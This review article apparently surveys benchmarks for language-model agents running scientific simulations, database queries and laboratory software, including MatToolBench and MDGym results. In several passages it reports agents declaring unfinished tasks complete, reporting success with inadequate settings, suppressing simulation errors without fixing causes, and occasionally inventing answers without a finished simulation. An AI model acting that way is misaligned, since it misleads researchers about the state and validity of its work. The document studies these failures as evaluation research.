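# Evaluating language-model agents on multi-step scientific and engineering workflows

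## How agents run scientific workflows and how they are tested

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action. Materials scientists and engineers quickly took an interest in such agents because much of their daily work already runs through files and command lines. An agent can look up a crystal structure in a database, write the input file for a simulation, run it, analyse the output and propose a design. Such a job is a workflow, a chain of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. To measure how well agents do this work, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

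Research on these agents has grown markedly since 2023, according to the review *Computational materials agents* (Hu and Wang, 2026). The early benchmarks in materials science were question-and-answer tests. Later ones had a model write code for materials libraries, and the newer ones have an agent run the simulation software itself, sometimes from the first request to the final number. Scores on question-and-answer tests turned out to be poor predictors of performance on the other tasks. In *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), models that correctly answered 80 to 90% of the questions about molecular simulation solved at most 30% of the harder simulation problems.

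### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

A language model by itself only produces text. The software that gives it tools, memory and a loop is called a harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are widely used harnesses. Codex CLI puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to a program, database or simulator (for example, to run a shell command). The harness runs the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back, repeating this until the model returns a final message. If the output is an error, the agent's next attempt is called a repair round.

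A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and the outputs it saw in one run. Researchers read trajectories to find out why a run failed, since the final answer alone seldom shows the reason.

A test result always reflects both the model and the harness, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) includes both in its definition of evaluating an agent. Scientific knowledge can be in the model or the harness. Hu and Wang describe systems in which a general harness uses "skills", each a packaged procedure for one job. In one of their cases, a study of how methane burns combined separate skills for converting molecules, packing them into a box, running the simulation and analysing the motion.

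### What the simulation programs compute

Density functional theory (DFT) is an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of electrons. Given the positions of the atomic nuclei, a DFT program finds the distribution of electrons with the lowest energy. From that it derives the energy of the whole structure, the force on each atom and properties such as the band gap, which separates insulators from conductors. The calculations take a lot of computing time, so most cover no more than a few hundred atoms. VASP and Quantum ESPRESSO are two common DFT programs.

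Molecular dynamics (MD) simulates how atoms move, leaving out the electrons. The program computes the force on every atom, uses Newton's laws to move each one forward by one time step, and repeats. A step lasts about a femtosecond, so one nanosecond of simulated time takes about a million steps. The forces usually come from a force field, a set of formulas with fitted constants for bonds, charges, and the attraction and repulsion between atoms. Biologists mostly use GROMACS, which its developers tuned for proteins and membranes. LAMMPS covers a wider range of materials, including metals, polymers and granular matter.

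Engineers work at larger scales, where individual atoms no longer matter. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the space that a fluid fills into small cells and solves the equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and often energy in each. This gives the velocity and pressure throughout the flow, from which an engineer can calculate the drag on a wing. OpenFOAM, an open-source CFD package, reads its input from a folder of text files that describe the mesh, the fluid, the boundaries and the solver.

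Finite element analysis (FEA) divides an object into small elements, approximates the displacement or temperature within each by a simple function, and solves for all the elements together. Engineers use it to predict where a bracket will bend under load or how heat will spread through a chip. COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial program, can combine several kinds of physics in one model.

Materials databases let researchers reuse existing calculations. A typical record holds a crystal structure (the size and shape of the repeating unit cell, and the element and position of each atom in it) and properties such as formation energy or band gap. *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales* (Nasir, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) lists the Materials Project, NOMAD, JARVIS and AFLOW as the major platforms, and OPTIMADE as a standard for exchanging data between them. In the large computed databases,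 most property values come from DFT. Common DFT approximations underestimate band gaps, so an agent that copies a band gap from a record and reports it as a measured value will often give a number that is too low.

### An example: diffusion in molten salt

Suppose the task is to find the diffusion coefficient of sodium ions in molten table salt at 1,200 K, about 125 degrees above the melting point. The diffusion coefficient, D, measures how fast particles spread through random thermal motion. Finding it with LAMMPS takes five steps, each of which can go wrong.

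The agent first downloads the crystal structure of sodium chloride from a database and repeats the eight-ion unit cell five times in each direction, which gives 1,000 ions. It then writes the ions to a data file, where each ion's line needs a column for its charge. If the agent's input script declares an atom style that has no such column, LAMMPS stops with a message about the file's format. According to *Errors and warnings details*, a chapter of the LAMMPS manual, a wrong atom style is the most common cause of that message. Kumar and colleagues class this kind of fault as a specification error, in which the parts of an input are each valid but together describe an incomplete or inconsistent simulation.

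The agent then sets up the force field. Charged ions act on one another over long distances, so a sound model includes forces from far beyond the nearest neighbours. An agent might leave out these long-range forces or take constants from a paper that uses other units, and LAMMPS accepts both inputs. The program can check the units tag in most of the force-field files that come with it, but files from publications may lack the tag, and then no warning appears. The LAMMPS developers write in *Common issues that are often regarded as bugs* that the program "cannot figure out your physics or numerical mistakes". An agent that makes either mistake therefore causes a silent error, meaning that the run finishes with a wrong result and no error message.

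Specification errors and silent errors overlap. A specification error is a fault in the input, and it may or may not stop the program. Leaving out the long-range forces between ions, for example, is arguably both. Kumar and colleagues counted specification errors from the messages that the simulation programs printed, so their counts exclude any that produced no message.

The third step is equilibration, in which the crystal melts and settles. The agent first has the program shift the ions to a nearby lower-energy arrangement to remove overlaps, then heats the system. For diffusion, Maginn, Messerly and colleagues (2019), in *Best Practices for Computing Transport Properties*, recommend a run at constant pressure until the density settles, then one at constant volume with that density, then one at constant energy. A perfect simulated crystal can stay solid well above its real melting point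 because it has no surface or defect where melting could start. An agent that heats it too briefly will carry on with a hot solid, even though the log file shows the right temperature and a steady energy and LAMMPS prints no error.

The production run comes next and records the positions that the analysis will use. If the timestep is much too long, ions overshoot, crash into each other and fly off. LAMMPS counts the atoms every time it prints its status output and by default stops with an error if any are missing. But it also has a setting that ignores lost atoms, meant for cases such as evaporation, and an agent can use it to suppress the error without fixing the cause. A timestep that is only slightly too long may give wrong positions without causing any visible trouble. The thermostat, the algorithm that holds the temperature steady, can also distort the results. Some thermostats randomize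 the atoms' velocities, and with strong coupling these slow diffusion dramatically. This is one reason Maginn and colleagues prefer to record the motion at constant energy, without a thermostat.

The last step turns positions into a number. The mean squared displacement (MSD) is the squared distance that an ion has moved after a time t, averaged over all the sodium ions and over many starting moments. Random motion contributes 2Dt along each direction of space, and in three dimensions the contributions add up to

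MSD = 6Dt

so D is the slope of the MSD against time, divided by 6. If the MSD rises by 600 square ångströms in 100 picoseconds, the slope is 6 and D is 1 square ångström per picosecond, or 10⁻⁸ m²/s.

This looks like the easy part, and it has the most ways to fail without a message:

- The simulated box repeats in every direction, so an ion that leaves on the right comes back in on the left. If the agent uses these wrapped positions, an ion that has travelled far seems to have stayed nearby, and D comes out too low.
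- At very short times ions move freely, before their neighbours deflect them, and at very long times the data are noisy. Only the middle of the curve should go into the fit. In 2019 Maginn and colleagues knew of no objective rule for finding it. They suggested plotting the logarithm of the MSD against the logarithm of time and looking for a slope of 1.
- The divisor is twice the number of dimensions. One of the MDGYM problems has a two-dimensional liquid, where the right divisor is 4, and an agent that divides by 6 from habit reports two thirds of the true value.
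- Diffusion in a small box is too slow. The usual correction adds 2.837 k<sub>B</sub>T/(6πηL), where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, η the viscosity and L the width of the box. For a 3-nanometre box of salt with a viscosity of 1 millipascal-second, that comes to about 8% of the D above.

Careful researchers write these choices down. For *Distilling Large-Scale Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to Predict Long-Timescale Electrolyte Transport Properties* (2026), the team discarded the first 2 nanoseconds of each run and fitted the longest stretch of at least twelve points in which the logarithmic slope stayed within 0.15 of 1. They then applied the box-size correction, using a viscosity computed from the same simulations, and averaged over four independent runs. Another team could reasonably choose a somewhat different window and get a somewhat different D from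 the same trajectory.

### Why this differs from testing software

An agent that fixes bugs usually gets clearer feedback on its mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, gives the agent a reported problem from a Python project and accepts its fix if the failing tests then pass and the tests that already passed still pass. The agent can usually run the project's own tests, see which one failed and on which line, and try again. The agent with the unmelted salt gets a plausible number from a program that exited normally, so nothing prompts a repair.

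Kumar and colleagues treat this as the main difference between the two kinds of work. The timestep, force field, equilibration, box size and analysis must all be right at once, and the simulation program doesn't enforce any of them. Researchers can't simply write a test for them either, because the right answer is usually unknown until someone has run a correct simulation.

Simulations have their own checks, but the agent must choose to run them. In a constant-energy run, the energy should not drift. In a uniform liquid, the values of D along x, y and z should agree. A second method, based on how quickly the ions' velocities lose their direction, should give the same D within statistical error. Maginn and colleagues recommend all three checks. Each would catch only some faults, and a force field with the wrong constants would pass them all, because the program would be correctly simulating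 a substance other than salt. To catch that error, the agent has to compare its result with a known value for this liquid or a similar one.

### Grading the answer and paying for the simulation

Benchmark builders compute or look up the right answer, called the reference value, in advance and hide it from the agent. There are three common ways to grade the agent's work, with or without this value. Under fixed rules, a program checks whether the answer lies within a tolerance of the reference value, since two correct simulations of the same liquid will not agree to the last digit. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) allows 10% by default. Fixed rules take little compute and give repeatable results, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form or accept a right number from a wrong method. Hu and Wang describe a run in which an agent got an accuracy of 0.8894, against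 a published value of about 0.89, after using the wrong temperature feature and a different subset of the data. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work against written criteria, can catch such errors, but its verdicts vary when it grades the same work again and need checking against human experts. The third way is to check only that the code runs. GENIUS, a system that writes Quantum ESPRESSO inputs, was tested on whether an input got through a 60-second run. In the salt example, a check like that would not catch the missing long-range forces, the unmelted crystal or any mistake in the fit.

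When tasks have several checks, the full-success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every check, and partial credit is the share of a task's checks that it passes. If a task checks density and D, an agent that gets only the density right receives half credit and does not count as a full success. Scores also depend on how much guidance the task gives through method details, hints or documentation. The prompt "Find D for sodium in molten salt at 1,200 K" leaves every choice above to the agent. A task that names the force field, the timestep, the length of each run and the fitting window tests mainly whether the agent can write a correct input file.

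Zhang and colleagues describe three ways benchmark builders handle computationally demanding simulations. They can leave them out, but then the tasks cover only light computation. CORE-Bench, for example, includes only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes. They can rerun the simulations in every attempt, which is slow: one pass of a single agent through MDGYM takes about 82 hours. Or they can run the demanding part once beforehand and have the agent either prepare the input files, which a program can check without running them, or analyse the stored output. This works well for standard packages, whose input formats are fixed, but an agent that starts from stored output isn't tested on producing it.

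## Querying materials databases and operating laboratory software: MatToolBench

In the molten-salt example, the agent first fetched a crystal structure from a database. Much of the other work in a materials laboratory is done in desktop programs designed for people using a mouse. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) tests agents on both kinds of work, with 204 tasks on ten tools, all inside a Windows 11 virtual machine.

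A hundred of these are screen tasks, twenty for each of five programs. JADE analyses X-ray diffraction patterns, Avantage handles X-ray photoelectron spectra (used to identify the elements at a surface), DigitalMicrograph processes electron microscope images, VESTA draws crystal structures and Materials Studio builds molecular models. The agent receives a screenshot, returns a mouse or keyboard action and receives the next screenshot. In another sixteen tasks, the agent makes a figure in the plotting program OriginPro, normally by pasting a Python script into its built-in editor.

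In the 80 code tasks, the agent sees only text. It writes a Python script, and the harness runs it and returns the output or error message. Sixty tasks query databases, with twenty each for the Materials Project, OQMD (a large collection of DFT results) and databases that follow the OPTIMADE standard. The other twenty use pymatgen, a Python library for handling crystal structures and simulation files. The last eight tasks in the benchmark involve passing files from one tool to another.

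Materials scientists split the longer tasks into separate checks. In one of the hardest Avantage tasks, the agent must import a carbon spectrum, copy it to a second window, add a constant of 3333 to the copy, stack the two windows and save the result. The agent can earn up to seven points, for importing the spectrum, copying it, opening the right dialog, typing in the number, shifting the curve, arranging the windows and saving the file. After the run, a program checks the final screen with text recognition and pixel tests and looks for the saved file. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent used menus or keyboard shortcuts.

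### Results

Wu and colleagues ran seven models and stopped each run after 50 steps. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Screen tasks, full success | Screen tasks, partial credit | OriginPro, full success | Code tasks, full success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.0 | 51.0 | 68.8 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 49.9 | 56.3 | 41.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.0 | 46.0 | 25.0 | 36.2 |
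| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 | 12.5 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.0 | 45.0 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.0 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.0 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 8.8 |

The best full-success rate on screen tasks was 25%, although five of the models earned about half of the available points. Opening the right file often earns a point, so an agent with half credit may have loaded the data but done little of the analysis. Agents based on GPT-5 have reached 63.5% on Windows Agent Arena, which tests everyday Windows tasks with the same 50-step limit. The harness and graders differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much harder the scientific software is.

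In the OriginPro column, a task counts as a success if an image file exists at the right path, whatever the image shows. GPT-5.4's 68.8% therefore means that it exported an image in 11 of 16 tasks. An LLM judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the figures separately for correctness and appearance, and its ratings do not affect the success rate. They correlated with human ratings at 0.69, but on so few examples that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.89.

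### Why one database looked so much easier than another

GPT-5.4 passed 17 of the 20 OPTIMADE tasks and 3 of the 20 Materials Project tasks. The two sets of tasks use different interfaces, ask for different things and have different grading rules. Different underlying data can't explain the gap, because the OPTIMADE example in the agent's prompt points to the Materials Project's own OPTIMADE server.

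| Tool | What the grader accepts | Full success, lowest to highest of seven models (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPTIMADE | A valid query that saves valid values | 10–85 |
| OQMD | Values that match a reference file | 0–50 |
| Pymatgen | A file that matches the reference line by line | 15–35 |
| Materials Project | Values within 0.1% of the reference (14 tasks) or a line-by-line match (6 tasks) | 10–25 |

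It makes sense for the OPTIMADE rule to be loose, because results differ between providers and change over time. One task also has no fixed answer, since the agent must pick five structures at random from those with exactly four elements. The grader rejects malformed files and unrelated values but has no reference value to compare with. If a task calls for the number of structures containing lithium, an agent can save a plausible wrong count and pass.

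The Materials Project rule has the opposite weakness, since it can fail correct answers. One task is to count all the titanium dioxide entries, and that number changes whenever the database gains or loses an entry. A correct answer then fails unless someone updates the reference count.

Strict matching may also explain the low pymatgen scores. Some of these tasks are very simple, such as computing the volume of a hexagonal cell from its two side lengths or reporting how many atoms a caesium chloride cell contains. Yet no model passed more than 35% of the pymatgen tasks. I doubt that GPT-5.4 couldn't do this arithmetic, and I would guess that the line-by-line comparison rejected some right answers because their format was unexpected. Wu and colleagues checked the screen graders against labelled results and found an average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of 0.98. They give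 no such figure for the code graders.

The interfaces also differ. An OPTIMADE query is a web address with a short filter, such as `nelements=4`, and the filter language is the same for every database that follows the standard. The Materials Project tasks require the project's own Python client, whose functions have changed between versions. The example in the prompt covers only the client's general search, but many tasks need more specialised data, such as elastic constants, phonons or the piezoelectric tensor.

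Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the examples by removing them from the prompt. GPT-5.4 fell from 15% to 0% on the Materials Project, but only from 85% to 75% on OPTIMADE, and Doubao Seed 1.8 stayed at 70% on OPTIMADE. They conclude that hints help most where a tool's conventions are rare or unstable, since the model otherwise has to reconstruct them from memory. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Each database has only twenty tasks, so the fall to zero amounts to three tasks. The loose OPTIMADE check would also hide some errors both with and without the examples.

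### Documentation and repair in MatTools

*MatTools* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment on documentation, supports the same conclusion with older models. It has two tests built around pymatgen. One has 69,225 multiple-choice questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote from the library's code and documentation. The other has 49 coding problems about crystal defects, such as finding the energy of an extra atom squeezed into gallium nitride, and covers 138 properties in total. The best general-purpose models answered more than 80% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On the coding problems, GPT-4o on its own wrote code that ran 46% of the time and got 18% of the properties right.

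Letting GPT-4o search the official documentation raised the share of properties it got right to about 24%. Documentation written by Gemini, with a description and usage examples for each function, raised it to 40%. When the agent could also read the output of its code and try again, about 85% of its programs ran and about 55% of the properties were right.

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures by hand, and the repair rounds changed which types of error were common. GPT-4o alone made 16 import errors, in which the code failed to load something it needed, and 7 calls to functions that don't exist. The agent with documentation and repair rounds made 5 import errors and 1 call to a nonexistent function. But it made 12 logic errors, where the code runs but the method is wrong, compared with 5 for GPT-4o alone. Some of that increase probably comes from programs that would otherwise have crashed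 before they reached the faulty logic. Even so, error messages won't reveal most of the remaining errors.

### When the data are in papers

Many measured properties appear only in published papers. *The Reliability Gap in Agentic Evidence Verification for Materials Science*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, tested general-purpose agents on 200 open papers from SuperCon, a database of superconductors. In one workflow, the agent extracted several properties from the raw PDFs, including their figures and tables. In the other, it searched the live web for precedents, and some of these tasks involved verifying negative results. Earlier evaluations often supplied clean text or a fixed collection of documents.

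The agents often found the right material or property but could not reliably extract the exact value. They also failed to ensure that correct answers came from valid sources. Checking only the number would not reveal this second failure, which matters because a researcher who cannot find the value in the cited source has to start the search again.

### Declaring success too early

A MatToolBench run ends when the agent declares that it has finished, gives up or runs out of steps. The false termination rate is the share of agent-ended runs that had not passed every check. On screen tasks, this rate averaged 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also used fewer steps on average (36, against 42), so it seems to have been quicker to declare unfinished tasks complete.

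On database tasks, the false termination rate adds little to the success rate. Runs by the stronger models averaged two steps, which fits one script followed by a declaration of success, with no repair round. Nearly every run therefore ended by the agent's own choice, so the false termination rate is essentially the failure rate. In runs this short, the false termination and success rates should add up to about 100%, but two published pairs don't. Wu and colleagues list 100% and 15% for GPT-5.4 on the Materials Project, and 20% and 30% for Kimi K2.5 on OQMD. At least one figure in each pair is probably wrong or comes from different runs. The prompt told the agent to handle errors gracefully. A script that catches its own errors can finish normally after a failed query, which might be one reason agents so rarely tried again.

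To see how runs went wrong, Wu and colleagues read trajectories from Doubao Seed 1.8 and found four recurring patterns:

- **Clicking the wrong thing.** In one Avantage task the agent kept hitting similar-looking toolbar icons, each click opened a new data grid, and by step 40 it had reached number 19. About 30% of the screen trajectories they inspected had at least one such error, and the agent recovered in half of those.
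- **Stopping too early.** In another Avantage task the agent saw a highlighted tab labelled "Display Modes", took it as a sign that the job was done and stopped after six steps. Avantage highlights that tab by default, and the agent had not imported any data.
- **Repeating a failed action.** An agent in Materials Studio alternated between two folder entries in an import window until its steps ran out.
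- **Missing knowledge of the field or the tool.** Some scripts gave a lattice length in nanometres instead of ångströms, or called an outdated web address for a database. These were silent errors, and they scored zero.

MatToolBench's screen example of the fourth pattern is less convincing. The agent fitted a diffraction pattern correctly in JADE but failed to print the report to a PDF because the virtual machine had no PDF printer, and a materials scientist would have hit the same error message.

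Removing the workflow hints from the screen tasks also produced large drops. Doubao Seed 1.8 fell from 25% to 5% on JADE and from 20% to 0% on DigitalMicrograph. The hints that mattered mostly described each program's starting state. JADE opens with a dialog that accepts only reference patterns, and an agent that tries to load its data there gets stuck. DigitalMicrograph starts with a floating panel that can cover the file name in the title bar, and the grader checks for that name to confirm that the agent imported the file. Some of the DigitalMicrograph drop may therefore come from the grader not detecting work that the agent had done.

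### Handing files from one tool to the next

The eight mixed tasks require the agent to carry work from one tool to another. In one, the agent downloads the structure of silicon from the Materials Project as a CIF file (a standard text format for crystals), opens it in VESTA, deletes an atom and saves the result. In another, it analyses a diffraction pattern in JADE, exports the matching reference card and plots both in OriginPro. In the hardest, it starts with lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, and produces a separate folder of VASP inputs for each of three lithium contents.

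When one tool hands over to the next, the first must leave a file in the right place, with the right content and in a format the second can read. Partial credit was fairly high, between 33% and 60%, because agents earn points for a script that writes a structure file even if nothing afterwards works. Full success ranged from one task in eight to three in eight. Runs tended to fail when a desktop program had to export a file that the agent then couldn't find, read or reuse.

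The ranking on these mixed tasks means very little. Qwen3-VL-8B, the smallest model and the worst overall, tied for first with three successes. Wu and colleagues sensibly present the tasks as a diagnostic. There are only eight, each with a few stages, so they can't show how errors build up over long chains of tool calls.

### Agents that drive instruments

Laboratory instruments add a further difficulty because a bad command can waste material or damage equipment. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews a system for operating an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by scanning it with a fine tip. One agent writes Python code that controls the microscope directly, and another analyses the data. Researchers tested this system in 2025 on the AFMBench tasks, with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 among the models. The models struggled even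 to find the right passage in the documentation, and they did significantly worse when several agents had to work together. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

More recent models have been tested on atomic layer deposition (ALD), a way of growing very thin films. The reactor doses a surface with one gas, flushes it out, then does the same with a second gas. Each gas reacts only until it has used up the available sites, so every cycle adds the same thickness if the doses are long enough.

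Yanguas-Gil reports scores from 0 to 1 for nine models on turning a request into the right reactor command. The models averaged 0.96 on direct instructions, such as ten cycles of trimethylaluminium and water. The average fell to 0.82 when the request named only the product, such as ten cycles of alumina, and the agent had to work out which gases to use. On these requests, GPT-3.5 scored 0.39, GPT-5 0.93 and o3 0.96. Models did worse on processes that are rare in the literature and on counterintuitive chemistry, such as using an oxidant to grow a pure metal.

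Those tests involve a single decision. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, had agents based on o3 and GPT-5 tune a simulated reactor over several rounds. The aim was to find the shortest doses that still give nearly the full growth per cycle. In the basic version of the simulator, the growth per cycle is

G = G<sub>0</sub> (1 − e<sup>−k₁t₁</sup>)(1 − e<sup>−k₂t₂</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂)</sup>)

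where G<sub>0</sub> is the full growth, t₁ and t₂ are the dose times of the two gases, and k₁ and k₂ set how fast each one reacts. Take a slow first gas (k₁ = 1 per second) and a fast second one (k₂ = 4 per second). Two seconds of each give 86% of the full growth, and doubling the first dose gives 98%. The curve flattens gradually, so an agent that tries only short doses or small increases can mistake a slowing rise for the plateau.

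Yanguas-Gil ran each condition ten times, and the agents reported success in every run but one, though the doses they chose were sometimes too short. On a process with two slow gases and a full growth of 1 ångström per cycle, agents that started from a guess of 0.2 seconds reached an average growth of 0.92 ångström with o3 and 0.86 with GPT-5. From a guess of 2 seconds, both averaged 0.99. The chosen dose times also varied considerably between identical runs. With o3 and the short first guess, their standard deviation on the slow process was as much as 1 second, on an average of about 3 seconds. The agents' written reasoning about how ALD works was generally sound, but their earlier choices of what to measure sometimes misled them.

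## Running molecular dynamics simulations: MDGym

An agent that runs a molecular dynamics simulation has to choose dozens of settings that must fit one another, whereas the agents that tuned Yanguas-Gil's simulated reactor had little to choose besides the dose times. Kumar and colleagues' benchmark, MDGYM, tests agents on this work in LAMMPS and GROMACS. The first version came out in May 2026 with 169 problems. The latest version, from later in 2026, has 200 problems, split evenly between the two programs, for which agents must provide 366 quantities in all.

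The difficulty levels reflect how much work it takes to get from the simulation to the answer. In the 64 easy problems, the answer is a value that the program prints anyway, such as temperature or total energy. The 70 medium problems require further processing, for example to find the radius of gyration of a protein fragment, which measures how spread out the molecule is. The 66 hard problems require a special protocol (such as stretching or shearing the sample) or fitting a curve. They include finding Young's modulus, viscosity and the diffusion coefficient.

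Experts in molecular dynamics wrote the problems and ran simulations to get the reference values. They often started from example files in the programs' repositories and then changed the material, the ensemble or the loading, so that no agent could pass by running a stock example. The agent gets a description, a list of required quantities, the force-field and structure files, and a computer with both programs installed. Its time budget is 300 seconds plus three times the runtime of the reference simulation. Doubling the fixed 300 seconds on 50 problems improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance by only 4%, so lack of time explains few of that model's failures.

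### A sample problem and its score

In one problem, the agent must compute the average potential energy per atom in polyethylene. It repeats a cell of 20 carbon and 40 hydrogen atoms 17, 16 and 2 times along the three axes, which gives 32,640 atoms. It applies AIREBO, a force field for hydrocarbons, and gives the atoms random velocities for a temperature of 300 K. It then runs 1,000 steps of 0.5 femtoseconds each at constant energy and writes the average to a file. The time limit is 3,450 seconds, and the reference run took 1,050. The description specifies even the cutoff distance and how often LAMMPS prints its output, so the agent mainly has to turn complete instructions into a working LAMMPS input.

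A grading program accepts a value x if

|x − x<sub>ref</sub>| ≤ max(0.05 |x<sub>ref</sub>|, 2.77σ)

where x<sub>ref</sub> is the reference value and σ its standard error. The factor 2.77 is 1.96 × √2, because the agent's value and the reference each carry random error. The score for the problem is

s = accepted values / requested values

and a full success means s = 1. Suppose a problem asks for a density, known very precisely, and a diffusion coefficient with a σ of 4%. The agent may miss the density by 5% and the diffusion coefficient by 11%. If only one of the two is close enough, s is 0.5.

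A 5% error limit is loose for some quantities. The bond energy of polyethylene is roughly 4 electronvolts per atom, so the limit allows an error of about 0.2 in the sample problem. Thermal motion at 300 K contributes only about 0.04 electronvolts per atom, so an agent could start the atoms at 600 K by mistake and still pass.

Human evaluators also worked through some of the problems, and all 95 quantities they computed matched the reference values. In the first version, which had a flat 5% tolerance, five experts matched 87 of 95. The wider limit for noisy quantities probably accounts for much of the improvement.

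### Results for four models and three harnesses

Kumar and colleagues ran each model in Claude Code, Codex and the open-source harness OpenHands. The table gives the full-success rate over all 200 problems, in percent, and the mean of s over the three harnesses.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | OpenHands | Mean score s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.0 | 31.0 | 42.5 | 0.49 |
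| GPT 5.5 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 30.0 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.06 |

Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands solved the most problems at every level, with 69% of the easy ones (95% confidence interval 57% to 79%), 30% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones. The best rates were 67%, 24% and 26% in Claude Code, and 59%, 20% and 18% in Codex. In the May version, the best agent solved 21% of the easy problems and fewer than 10% of the others. That version used older models, a different set of problems and a stricter tolerance, so the rise doesn't come from better models alone.

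The mean scores are higher than the full-success rates partly because some quantities are much easier than others. Average temperature makes up 114 of the 366 quantities, and any stable run earns that point when a thermostat holds the temperature at a value given in the task.

The choice of model explained 16.4% of the variance in the scores and the choice of harness 0.14%, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model matters far more. That holds across the whole table, but the shares depend on which models were tested, and a small model that solves 4% of the problems widens the spread. The harness effects also partly cancel across models, since OpenHands gave Claude Opus 4.8 its highest mean score and GPT 5.5 its lowest. For someone choosing between these two models, the strongest tested, the harness mattered more. Moving Opus from Codex to OpenHands raised its full-success rate by 11.5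 points, while Opus and GPT 5.5 tied in Codex and were two points apart in Claude Code.

Each combination ran only once on the full benchmark. As a check, GPT 5.5 in Claude Code attempted a subset of 50 problems three times and solved 8, 7 and 7. The totals were similar, but it solved ten of the problems in some runs and not others. Given these totals, it solved at most four problems in all three runs.

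### Where the runs stopped

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read the simulation logs and recorded the last stage each run completed. On LAMMPS problems, 92% of Claude Opus 4.8's runs completed initialization, in which the program reads the input and computes the starting energies, but only 46% completed production. On GROMACS problems, the figures were 99% and 87%. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to complete initialization in 57% of its LAMMPS runs and 18% of its GROMACS runs.

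The other three models had their largest loss of LAMMPS runs, 24 to 29%, between equilibration and production. Some of that loss may come from how the stages were labeled. The polyethylene problem has a single short run and no separate equilibration, so a judge with a fixed list of four stages has to guess which stage that run belongs to.

Success rates also differed between the programs. GPT 5.5 in Claude Code solved 93% of the easy GROMACS problems, while no combination solved more than 53% of the easy LAMMPS ones. The usual GROMACS protocol for a protein in water varies little, which probably helps. Opus solved only 17 to 20% of the hard GROMACS problems. Since it completed production in most of its GROMACS runs, many of these failures must be simulations that finished but gave a wrong final value.

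### What the error messages show

For the runs that did stop with an error, Claude Sonnet 5 sorted the messages by type. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, disagreed on about 4% of a sample of 250. Kumar and colleagues then grouped the LAMMPS errors into four classes:

| Class | Example | Share of LAMMPS errors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification error | No force-field constants for one pair of atom types | 47.0 |
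| Syntax error | A misspelled command | 28.2 |
| Execution environment | A request for a graphics processor on a machine without one | 14.0 |
| Runtime instability | Lost atoms or a diverging energy | 10.7 |

The count pools all twelve combinations, so the models that fail most contribute the most to it. The environment errors are weak evidence of how well agents handle molecular dynamics, and the prompt may have encouraged them with its instruction not to check whether the environment was compatible.

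In GROMACS, 74.3% of the errors arose before the first time step. The program grompp combines the run settings, the coordinates and the topology (the list of molecules, bonds and force-field types) into one run file, and it stops if they don't agree. The most common fault, at 47.2%, involved index groups, which are named lists of atoms. For example, the settings file might couple a thermostat to a group called "Protein" when no such group exists. Topology errors made up another 16.6%. Both count as specification errors, since each file can be valid on its own but conflict with the others. Only 10.0% of GROMACS errors came from simulations that became unstable.

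Syntax errors are the most common problem, though, when counted by failed trajectory. They occur in 30% of the failed trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% of GPT 5.5's and 59% of Qwen's. The two counts define syntax errors differently. The trajectory count is based on phrases such as "unknown command", "invalid" or "fatal error", and GROMACS also prints "Fatal error" when an index group is missing. Many of these syntax errors are therefore probably specification errors.

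Agents seldom recovered from errors. After a syntax error, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 18% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 14.3%. DeepSeek stopped with time left and no answer in about a quarter of its failures, and GPT 5.5 did so in 4%. No model made up an answer without a completed simulation in more than 6% of its failures.

### Wrong values from error-free runs

The strongest models were more likely to fail with a simulation that ran without an error but a final answer that was wrong. This accounted for 22% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures and 38% of GPT 5.5's. The shares were only 6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1% for Qwen 3.8 27B, because their simulations seldom ran without an error.

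To find out whether the simulation or the analysis was at fault, Kumar and colleagues ran their own analysis script on the agent's output. They attributed the failure to the agent's analysis if the script gave the right value, and to the simulation if it didn't. Bad analysis accounted for 3% of Opus's failures and 7% of GPT 5.5's, and bad simulations for 18% and 31%. This method undercounts analysis errors, because a run with both faults counts only as a bad simulation.

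Kumar and colleagues also tested the analysis separately by giving the agents correct simulation outputs for 50 problems and asking them only to compute the requested quantities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 72%. When they had to complete the same problems from start to finish, Sonnet solved 20% and DeepSeek 44%.

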